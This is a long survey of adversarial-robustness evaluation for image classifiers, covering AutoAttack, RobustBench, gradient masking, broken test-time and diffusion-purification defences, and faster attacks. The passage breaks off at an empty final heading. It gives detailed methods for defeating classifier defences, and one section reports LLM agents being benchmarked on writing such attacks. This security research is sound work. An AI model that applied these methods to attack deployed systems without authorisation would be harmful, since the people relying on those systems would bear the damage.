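AutoAttack now automatically displays a warning that its result may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that means more than 20 additional images misclassified. As with transfer attacks, Square Attack's success where gradient attacks fail is a sign of gradient masking.

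The ranking also has a column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation that RobustBench has accepted. RobustBench ranks the models by this column. Anyone can submit a stronger attack.

In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking at ε = 8/255 listed 98 robust models. For 16 of them, the best known robust accuracy was lower than AutoAttack's figure. The difference was less than 0.4 points for 12 models and between 2 and 11 points for the other four. Those four were the k-winners-take-all network, a network with a neural ODE block, and two networks that use a component called MeanSparse. The warning had fired for the first two but for neither MeanSparse network. Since the warning was created because of the k-winners-take-all network, only the neural ODE network counts as an independent success for it.

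Agreement between the two columns does not mean that anyone has tried a stronger attack. For example, the ranking still gives AutoAttack's figure for the network by Qin and colleagues, although their own attack found a slightly lower one. The ranking lists the status of the warning as unknown for 31 of the 98 models, most of them older.

### From 44% to 73.71%

The network of Mądry and colleagues was 79th in the April 2026 ranking. The main improvements on it were:

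| Year | Main change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES (tested at ε = 0.031) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Additional unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network and additional images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Better data augmentation | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
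| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images and a redesigned network | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Much of this progress came from more training images. The 2020 network scored 65.87% with additional images, while another network in the same paper, with the same architecture, scored 57.14% without them. The basic defence has changed much less. The 2024 network is still trained on PGD examples, with ten steps per image and the TRADES loss from 2019.

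The record has stood since 2024. It still topped the project's own list in May 2026, and Bunzel noted in July that the newest model in RobustBench dated from 2024. There seems to be no higher published result outside the ranking, though one could easily be missed among so many papers.

### The MeanSparse correction

For a time, a different network ranked first under AutoAttack. In 2024, Amini and colleagues introduced MeanSparse, which they add to a network after adversarial training. It takes the values passed between the network's layers and replaces those close to their average with the average. The idea is that small variations around the average matter little for ordinary classification but help an attacker.

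Suppose a value averages 2.0 and MeanSparse replaces anything within 0.3 of that average with 2.0. If a change to the image raises the value from 2.2 to 2.25, the next layer receives 2.0 in both cases, so the gradient through this value is zero. At 2.35, however, the value passes through unchanged. The zero gradient at 2.2 gives a gradient attack no indication that a slightly larger increase would have an effect.

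Values far from their average pass through normally, so the network as a whole still has useful gradients. This explains why it could satisfy RobustBench's rules and why AutoAttack still fooled it on many images. An attacker can test it properly with BPDA, for instance by computing the gradient as if every value had passed through unchanged.

RobustBench lists the best MeanSparse network at 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.10% under both forms of APGD with BPDA. The network builds on the 2024 record holder, which scored 73.71%. MeanSparse therefore appeared to add 1.57 points, but the corrected score is 0.61 points lower than the record holder's.

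The same reversal occurred for three other networks with added components, including one in the CIFAR-100 ranking:

| Added component | Dataset | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
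| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The comparison is fair for MeanSparse because the original networks have no flattened values, so AutoAttack can use their gradients without BPDA. For the neural ODE block, the correction came from adding a transfer attack that used the original network as the surrogate.

The corrections moved the best MeanSparse network from first place to second on CIFAR-10, and the other MeanSparse network from third to seventh. The neural ODE network fell from fifth to 16th. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench now ranks MeanSparse second, behind the network it was built on. The later attack MALT lowered that network's figure by only 0.01 points.

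MeanSparse did not trigger the warning because the warning depends on Square Attack, which is much weaker than a good gradient attack on most robust networks. Square Attack can miss most of the images that a slightly impaired gradient attack misses. On the best MeanSparse network, APGD with BPDA lowered robust accuracy by the equivalent of 218 images, while Square Attack found fewer than the 21 needed for a warning. The warning is better at detecting severe failures of the gradient attacks than failures of two or three percentage points, but a difference of that size is enough to decide which network holds the record.

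Uncorrected figures are also still in use. Bunzel still calls MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 network, at 75.28%, and puts it first on the other three tasks. Under the ℓ2 limit, he gives it 87.28%, but the project's May 2026 list ranks it below a network with 84.97%. This hardly affects his main result, that even the most robust networks score well below the best ordinary classifiers on unaltered images (93.6% compared with 99.5% on CIFAR-10).

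### How far more computation could go

The current record comes from a study of why CIFAR-10 remains unsolved. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They varied the quality of the images too, measuring it by FID, a score for how much generated images differ from real ones as a group (lower is better). They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. One of these is

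$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the training runs. B′ and E′ depend on image quality. As the network and the dataset grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, and the loss approaches E′. In the fit, E′ was 0.56 for images from a good generator (FID 1.76) and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images (FID 0).

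According to the formulas, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Their record network took more computation to train, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

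The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly with further scaling and level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is up to a billion times the computation used for the record network, so Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress requires better training methods and architectures.

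The compute estimate and the plateau both extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. The simplest of the paper's three fits is a power law with no lower limit. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the minimum of 0.56 for the same images under the formula above. The training runs alone therefore do not establish that a limit exists or where it is.

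### Images that people also misread

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent evidence of a limit by testing people. Under AutoAttack, their record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including about 632 that it also misclassified without any attack. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images, and the three people then classified the originals.

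The people were right on about 64% of the attacked images, 25% lower than on the originals. If they had classified the other 7,371 images perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%. GPT-4 was right on 44.12% of the attacked images, so its accuracy on the whole set would have been 85.31% under the same assumption.

The study counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had produced what looked like a different object. In the rest, no object was clearly visible.

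The study was small, and its judges were not independent of the research team. People also misread more than a tenth of the originals, so the attack did not cause every error. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau may be partly a coincidence, because the plateau is for networks attacked directly, whereas the people saw images designed to fool a particular network. An attack aimed at the people might have fooled them more often.

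Removing the 727 invalid images raises the record network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Some increase was inevitable because the network had misclassified every removed image. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing such images from the benchmark, but a list based on one network's errors could favour that network over others. They also call for attacks that produce only images that still match their original label. Such attacks would avoid this problem but require a way to check the label automatically.

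RobustBench chose its perturbation sizes on the assumption that no permitted change alters an image's true label. If the 727 judgements are right, that assumption fails for up to 7% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255. A classifier that labelled every image as people do would be marked wrong on those images and could score at most 92.7%. Its maximum might be lower, because the study did not look for misleading versions of the other 7,371 images. A network could score higher only by keeping the original label on images that no longer show the original object.

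## Defences that a fixed set of attacks misjudges (2020–2026)

AutoAttack often overestimates the robustness of models that have useless gradients, produce random outputs or run an optimisation at test time, so RobustBench excludes them. Researchers still propose such models, and many of their papers report an AutoAttack figure.

### The argument for attacks designed by hand

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from recent machine-learning conferences, twelve for images and one for speech. By their account, almost all of the original papers had already included an adaptive attack. The new attacks needed no new techniques and stayed as close as possible to plain gradient steps on a suitable loss. The skill lay in finding the part of the defence that disrupted the gradient, or in noticing that the old attack optimised the wrong objective.

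One of the thirteen defences uses error-correcting codes. It gives each class a string of zeros and ones, trains a separate network to predict each digit, and picks the class whose string best matches the outputs. An attacker would have to flip several digits at once. The paper reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. It also reported nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, which is impossible for a real defence. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that limit lets an attacker turn every picture into the same flat grey, so no classifier can score much above 10% on ten equally common classes. The designers had taken the same results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as ε grew.

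The cause was in the code, which passed each network's output through a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1, then a logarithm, then softmax, before the cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. These steps are very unstable in computer arithmetic, though harmless in exact arithmetic. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing function and the first logarithm and switched to the CW loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. They brought it below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five starting points and counting any success along the way. A gradient attack that takes the model as given uses the damaged gradients, so someone had to read the code to find the problem.

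The other case is more instructive because Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold. It trains one detector per class, which should give a high score to images of its own class and a low score to altered images of other classes. In one version, the classifier predicts the class with the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low. The designers had written an adaptive attack that raises the highest score among the wrong detectors, but this can happen without changing the prediction. For example, if the attack raises the correct detector's score from 3 to 6 and the highest wrong score from 1 to 5, its loss increases from 1 to 5 but the classifier still predicts the correct class.

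The replacement fixes a target class t and first raises

$$L_t(x') = h_t(x') - \max_{i\neq t} h_i(x'),$$

where h_i is the score of detector i. Once t leads by a small margin, the attack raises h_t alone, so that the classifier doesn't reject the image. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is below what plain adversarial training achieves. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts took off only about one more point. The gradients had been fine all along. AutoAttack cannot run on this defence as it stands, since it has no notion of a rejected image.

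Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool, however sophisticated, can evaluate a defence comprehensively. They argue informally that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Of the four defences tested both by them and with AutoAttack, they count two as only partial successes for AutoAttack. Croce and Hein's final figures look better for AutoAttack, with a clear shortfall only on k-winners-take-all.

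### Defences that keep computing at test time

The strongest evidence on this kind of defence comes from *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022). The team included both creators of AutoAttack, who had little reason to be biased against fixed tests. They examined nine defences that adjust the image or the network each time they classify an image. Some "purify" the image by changing it to remove whatever the attacker added, and others adjust values inside the network. The table covers the eight defences tested on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The last column gives the robust accuracy of the same network with the test-time step switched off.

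| What the defence does at test time | Running time, compared with the bare network | Published | Corrected | Bare network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Moves the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Purifies with a self-supervised loss | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Passes features through a neural ODE layer | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
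| Purifies with a detector of altered images | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Adds noise and removes it with a learned denoiser | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Takes one correcting step guided by a discriminator | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Adjusts the image until two altered copies agree | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

In the first five rows, the bare network was already robust. Those defences used up to 407 times the computation, but none made the network more robust and four made it less so.

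AutoAttack misjudged these defences for several unrelated reasons. One is that its code returns the original image when the attack fails or the model already misclassifies that image. This is harmless if the tester only wants to count how many images the model still classifies correctly, but some designers ran AutoAttack on the bare network and used the results as a transfer attack on the full defence. If the bare network resists on 54% of images, more than half of the transferred images are unmodified. The neural ODE defence scored 60.9% against images made this way, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues instead transferred the highest-loss images that APGD had found, whether or not they fooled the bare network.

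The defence in the table's first row weakens both the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack and its Square Attack. It nudges the image towards whichever class the network already predicts. Apart from rare rounding effects, this never changes a prediction, so it cannot add robustness. However, it makes the network almost certain of its prediction on nearly every input. The cross-entropy gradient then becomes very small, and Square Attack becomes less effective because it relies on changes in scores that now barely move. AutoAttack's built-in warning would therefore probably not trigger. Croce and colleagues instead used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries, robust accuracy under RayS was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

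BPDA, the usual shortcut for estimating gradients, treats a chain of optimisation steps as if it left the image unchanged, which gets less accurate as the chain gets longer. The last defence in the table uses eleven purification strengths with five steps each, and its designers had tested it mostly with attacks transferred from the network without purification. Croce and colleagues took the gradient at every intermediate image and followed the average, so that the attack pushed all the intermediate images towards misclassification. Over 1,000 iterations, accuracy fell to 3.7%.

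An attack on a randomised defence needs to average over the randomness, and its success depends on what it averages. Mixup Inference, another of Tramèr and colleagues' cases, blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the network's outputs over the blends. Its designers tested it by running several ordinary attacks and averaging the resulting images. This left roughly 57% robust accuracy, because averaging failed attacks mostly gives another failed attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the blending at every step, which reduced robust accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the network without the defence.

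The learned denoiser is the only purifier in the table that clearly adds robustness, since the network it protects has none on its own. Its designers approximated the gradient with BPDA, although every step of the defence was differentiable. Using true gradients, averaged over 200 random repeats at each of only ten APGD steps, cut robust accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7%. AutoAttack's version for randomised models averages over 20 repeats per step.

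### Diffusion-based purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known purifier, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. Its diffusion model removes the added noise in many small steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three reasons why AutoAttack fails on such defences: gradients vanish or explode over the denoising steps, storing those steps takes too much memory, and the noise differs from run to run.

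To save memory, Nie and colleagues computed the gradient with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate steps by solving an equation instead of storing them. The gradient's accuracy therefore depends on the numerical solver. They also argued that DiffPure does not depend on gradient masking, because it scored higher against Square Attack than against AutoAttack. This is weak evidence, because Square Attack does badly on randomised models whether or not they mask gradients.

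Later tests support this doubt. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 81.45% under BPDA, but at 46.84% when the attack used gradients through the full purification process. For GDMP, a similar defence, the figures were 75.59% and 24.06%. They also found AutoAttack weaker against these defences than PGD with averaged gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) recomputed intermediate steps on demand to get exact gradients within ordinary memory limits, and also found both defences weaker than first claimed. According to *ADBM* (2024), even the improved tests were still insufficient, and the number of attack steps and random samples still affected the results.

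Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) go further in *DiffBreak*, arguing that a gradient attack works mainly on the diffusion model, not on the classifier behind it, so that the purified image is itself adversarial. They therefore reject the idea that purification pulls an altered image back towards natural ones. They attribute the high published figures to inaccurate gradients and to the practice of testing each adversarial image with a single random purification.

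To see the effect of the second fault, suppose an altered image fools the defence on 20% of random draws. A single test will count the defence as robust to that image 80% of the time, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times will succeed with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. *DiffBreak* reports that the robustness of diffusion-based purification collapses once the test accounts for randomness and resubmission.

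Whether an attack should be allowed to resubmit the same image depends on the threat model, and resubmission penalises any randomised classifier. Tramèr and colleagues tested a generative classifier that misclassified unaltered images on 5–10% of runs. Submitting an unaltered image ten times would produce at least one error 40–65% of the time. Results that allow resubmission should therefore include the figure for unaltered images under the same rule.

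Even with more repeats, averaging gradients over all the random draws can make an attack ineffective, as Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *DiffHammer*. If half the draws push a pixel up and half push it down by the same amount, the average is zero and the attack leaves the pixel unchanged, even if either direction alone would have fooled the model on half of the draws. Their attack instead concentrates on the purifications that look vulnerable.

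*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for a version of DiffPure under an attack from *DiffBreak* that makes smooth, low-frequency changes. A measure of visual similarity guides this attack in place of a standard norm limit, so the result belongs to a different threat model from the 46.84% and does not replace it. *TARO* also presents a new purifier that holds up substantially better under the same attack, but nearly every purifier's first paper has reported good results against the attacks of its time.

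### A 2026 defence with no adversarial training

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that is trained without adversarial examples and does not purify its inputs. Its units are rotating vectors, and at each step neighbouring vectors turn one another towards the same direction, which is meant to damp small disturbances. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then learns the labels. Training took about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, 358 times fewer than for the RobustBench record holder.

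The arrows start at random angles, so Habibi and colleagues used AutoAttack's version for randomised models. It gave 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, nominally above the record of 73.71%. To their credit, they ran several further tests:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack for randomised models, 20 repeats | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, five restarts, five repeats | 76.10% |
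| PGD on a ResNet-50, transferred | 70.59% |

In the last row, an attacker who knew nothing about the arrows lowered accuracy six points further than one with full access, which is a classic sign of gradient masking. The model's accuracy under attack is therefore at most 70.59%, below the record. Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% in their abstract, though they concede that this is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it.

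They infer from the Square Attack result that the gradients are informative, but this inference is no more reliable here than it was for DiffPure. Their comparison with earlier randomised defences also has a problem, because they need to beat DiffPure's original 71.29% rather than the 46.84% that Lee and Kim measured.

Other details in the paper are reasons for caution. All the robust models used two-dimensional arrows. Using four dimensions raised clean accuracy to 92% but dropped robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional arrows are too tightly coupled for an attacker to exploit, but the gradients may also just work better in four dimensions. Two training runs listed with identical settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%, so either the table omits a difference or the effect is fragile.

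None of the tests is designed specifically for the arrows, and some obvious tests are missing. Habibi and colleagues also trained a version with fixed starting angles, which scored 76.81% under the same protocol. Because that version is deterministic, they could have run all four standard attacks on it, including targeted APGD and FAB. A tester could also compute adversarial images on the four-dimensional network, whose gradients clearly work, and transfer them. The idea may still have merit, since 70.59% without adversarial training would be remarkable, but even that number isn't trustworthy until someone has seriously tried to break the model.

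### Why a fixed minimum still helps

Requiring an adaptive attack in place of AutoAttack would change little for such models, because papers already supply adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues note that the share of defence papers with one rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, yet they still got past every defence they chose. Reporting an adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness because the result depends on the skill of the attack's author, who usually also designed the defence. In two of the nine papers that Croce and colleagues examined, the designers' adaptive attack did no better than a non-adaptive one.

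Adaptive results are also hard to compare. If one defence keeps 45% accuracy under its designers' attack and another keeps 40% under theirs, the first may be more robust or may have faced a weaker attack. Croce and colleagues found that the most effective attack differed from one defence to the next, and they could not offer a standard procedure. They also argue that standard tests let a field track real progress. A fixed test runs the same attacks on every model, so designers cannot leave out one that works against their defence.

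The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Tramèr and colleagues still want non-adaptive results reported, but in an appendix, as a check that simple attacks fail. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test. For a randomised or purifying defence, the robust accuracy measured with a fixed set of attacks is an upper bound that may be tens of percentage points too high, so the claim of robustness should rest on the adaptive result.

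### Automating the adaptation

The nine attacks in the 2022 study consist almost entirely of known parts: APGD, BPDA, averaging over randomness, transfer from the bare network, and a choice of loss. This suggests a middle course, in which a program searches for the right combination of components, as Yao and colleagues proposed in 2021. Such a search can find only attacks that can be built from the components it is given. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a more recent toolkit that screens models for gradient masking and then selects from more than 50 attacks, but these too are existing methods.

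An AI agent that reads a defence's code and writes its own attack is not limited to a fixed set of attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test this ability. They started from 612,495 papers, narrowed them to 211 distinct defences with public code, and tried to run them. Most did not work after a few hours' effort, but 46 papers gave 51 working implementations. They added 24 simplified versions of defences from a self-study course for comparison. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the usual limits. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

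General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues split the job into four steps. The counts below are for the real defences:

| Step completed | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on an image | 31 of 51 | 18 of 51 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 | 14 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 | 9 |
| Carry out a working PGD attack | 11 | 3 |

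The models ranked differently on the simplified versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke only six to nine of the 51 real defences (the paper gives inconsistent counts), so the task is evidently much easier when the code is clean and written for teaching.

In half of its 40 failures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never had a gradient to follow because it could not get the defence running in a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Only a minority of the failures came from what Tramèr and colleagues regard as the hard part, seeing why a gradient is misleading and finding a way round it, but the agents did badly at this. One agent replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient, the sum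 of the input pixels, which was nonzero but useless. Giving the model the published attack on a defence did not help much either.

The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. Agents have improved most at work like running old, badly documented research code. The cost was already low, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

Tramèr and colleagues show that no attack fixed in advance can suffice, because a designer can always build a defence that defeats it. This doesn't rule out success by an agent that studies the defence before writing an attack, since such an agent is no more fixed in advance than a human expert is. But robustness scores would again be hard to compare, because they would depend on which agent attacked and how long it ran.

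## Cheaper and stronger attacks for the same measurement (2021–2026)

The usual complaint about AutoAttack on ordinary adversarially trained networks is that it is slow. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* that a run often takes longer than training the model. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several attacks that measure the same quantity, robust accuracy at a fixed ε, with much less computation. (Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks measure something else, the smallest successful change to each image.) Most of the new attacks also find a few adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses, so they help show how much AutoAttack overestimates robust accuracy.

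### Which of the four attacks do the work

Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack's standard pipeline on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 2025, adding one attack at a time. Three of their four models were adversarially trained networks from RobustBench. The fourth was a ResNet-18 with the k-winners-take-all activation, which masks its gradients. At ε = 8/255, two of the models gave these results:

| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10, success rate | Passes per image | k-winners-take-all, success rate | Passes per image |
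|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + APGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

The success rates are shares of all 1,000 images and evidently include those that the model misclassifies without any attack. Otherwise the WideResNet, which correctly classifies 92.4% of unaltered test images, would have a robust accuracy of about 60%, but it is about 67% in other tests.

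On the WideResNet, FAB and Square Attack took more than three quarters of the computation and broke no further images. On each of the three adversarially trained networks, they broke at most two more images out of 1,000 under every setting in the study. A test of that size could miss a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point, but results on full test sets agree with it. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, ran only the two APGD attacks on the network that leads the CIFAR-100 ranking and measured 42.67%, the same figure as AutoAttack.

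Melis and colleagues therefore recommend using only the two APGD attacks for ordinary robust models, and the full set when the tester suspects gradient masking. But AutoAttack's built-in warning of gradient masking depends on Square Attack, so a sensible compromise would be to run Square Attack on a sample of images. On the k-winners-take-all network, it broke 45% of the images that had survived the other three attacks, so testing 50 of those images would have been enough to reveal gradient masking.

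Other shortcuts measure robustness less accurately. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a reduced AutoAttack that uses a quarter of the test images and 40 iterations instead of 100. Its robust accuracies were about 0.5 points above RobustBench's. The difference matters little when a paper tests all its models the same way, but such figures shouldn't be compared directly with RobustBench's.

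### MALT: choosing better targets

AutoAttack chooses its nine target classes by their logits, but a class with a high logit can have a distant decision boundary. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, instead rank the classes by the estimate of the distance to the boundary that FAB uses under the ℓ2 limit:

$$s_j = \frac{z_y(x)-z_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_y(x)-\nabla_x z_j(x)\|}$$

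FAB recomputes this estimate at every iteration, while MALT computes it once, at the original image, and only to choose targets.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the model has three classes, with logits of 5 for the correct class, 4 for class A and 2 for class B:

| Wrong class | Gap to the correct class | Gradient difference | Its length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | 10 |
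| B | 3 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 6 |

AutoAttack would rank A first because it has the higher logit, and MALT would rank B first because its score is lower. If the model is linear and the ℓ2 limit is 8, an attack on B succeeds but an attack on A fails. With so few classes a tester can attack both, so the choice of targets matters only on datasets with many classes, like CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

MALT scores the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then runs targeted APGD with the DLR loss against the nine with the best scores. On one ImageNet image, it succeeded by targeting the class with the 52nd highest logit. Melamed and colleagues also tried scoring all 1,000 classes on one network, and its robust accuracy was the same as with 100.

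The ranking is exact only for a linear model under an ℓ2 limit. Melamed and colleagues' proof covers only some directions in two-layer networks. For deeper networks, they rely on measurements showing that gradients change fairly slowly between an image and its adversarial examples. A rough ranking is good enough, because a wrong one wastes some computation but cannot produce a false adversarial example.

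MALT needs at most 1,900 passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. When timed, it was about five times faster on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. The speedup was smaller on CIFAR-100 because more images there fall to AutoAttack's early stages and never reach the slow ones. Almost all of the reduction comes from leaving out AutoAttack's other three attacks. Targeted APGD with the usual targets would take 1,800 passes, and the new ranking adds 100. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that another single attack, BETA, was 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on leading RobustBench models and gave an estimate that was no worse.

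The better targets themselves account for only a few additional broken images. On five ImageNet networks, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke, plus one to three more out of 5,000. On Swin-L, a vision transformer, robust accuracy was 59.90% under AutoAttack, 59.94% under targeted APGD with the usual targets and 59.84% under MALT. On four CIFAR-100 networks, MALT broke between zero and seven additional images out of 10,000. To exclude gains due to chance, Melamed and colleagues counted only the CIFAR-100 images that MALT had pushed into a class outside the usual nine.

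### Better starts for the same attack

Untargeted APGD is much faster than targeted APGD but finds fewer adversarial examples. Al-Najjar and Jelasity narrowed this gap by combining the cross-entropy and DLR losses. Their Variant A computes the initial gradient with cross-entropy, then switches to DLR for the main run. According to them, the first step largely decides where the search begins, because it has size 2ε and can move every pixel to the edge of its allowed range. The reverse order did worse on every model where they tried it.

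Variant A+ adds a few preliminary steps that maximise the negative of the targeted DLR loss, with the tenth-ranked class as t:

$$\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}$$

The preliminary steps weaken the correct class, even though the ratio's numerator grows with that class's score, z_y. While the classifier is correct, z₍₁₎ equals z_y, so z_y also appears in the denominator. Because the tenth class scores below the third and fourth, lowering z_y shrinks the denominator proportionally more than the numerator, and the ratio rises. For example, with z_y = 5, a tenth logit of −1 and an average of 2 for the third and fourth, the ratio is 6/3 = 2. Lowering z_y to 4.5 raises it to 5.5/2.5 = 2.2. The preliminary steps also raise the scores of the third and fourth classes. Once the tenth-ranked class stops changing from step to step, the attack switches to ordinary DLR.

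| Attack | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Time | SVHN (house numbers), WideResNet-28-10 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s | 68.27% | 732 s |
| APGD, DLR | 68.23% | 276 s | 66.21% | 739 s |
| Variant A | 67.67% | 276 s | 65.11% | 739 s |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 275 s | 64.72% | 742 s |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s | 64.02% | 4,965 s |

On all twelve models, Variant A+ left slightly more robust accuracy than targeted APGD. The difference was under 0.2 points on eleven models and 0.7 on the SVHN model. Variant A+ was five to eight times faster with a single start, but less than twice as fast on the four models where it had five restarts. This makes it a good quick test, but it is less useful as an addition to AutoAttack, because the standard version already contains targeted APGD and hardly gains from a better untargeted attack.

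*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that chooses its starting points based on which earlier ones succeeded. It builds on a method that gives each class a random weight between −1 and 1, then spends a few steps raising the logits with positive weights and lowering the others before the main attack begins. After the first round, Adaptive Auto Attack adds up the weights that led to adversarial examples. If the total for the correct class is negative, later rounds draw that class's weight between −0.5 and 0.1; if it is positive, they draw it between −0.1 and 0.5.

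On some defences, successful attacks had more often started by raising the correct class's score, although one would expect a negative weight, which lowers that score, always to be better. Liu, Cheng and colleagues suspect that gradient masking is the cause. A test with the learned directions reversed confirms that starting points matter much more on such models. On the defence trained by adversarial interpolation, robust accuracy was 40.01% with learned directions, 42.52% with random ones and 55.47% with reversed ones. On Carmon and colleagues' ordinary adversarially trained network, the figures were 59.63%, 59.80% and 59.81%.

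Before each new round, the attack also sorts the images by how close they are to misclassification and drops the most resistant ones. The share dropped starts at zero, rises by 10 percentage points per round to 90%, and then rises slowly to 97%. The remaining images get more iterations. Dropped images count as robust, so the result is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy.

Adaptive Auto Attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on each of 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 defences, by 0.1 points on average. It used 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. The reductions were smallest on unusual defences such as feature scattering, where it used 2.7 times fewer forward passes and 1.5 times fewer backward passes.

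### Letting a program assemble the ensemble

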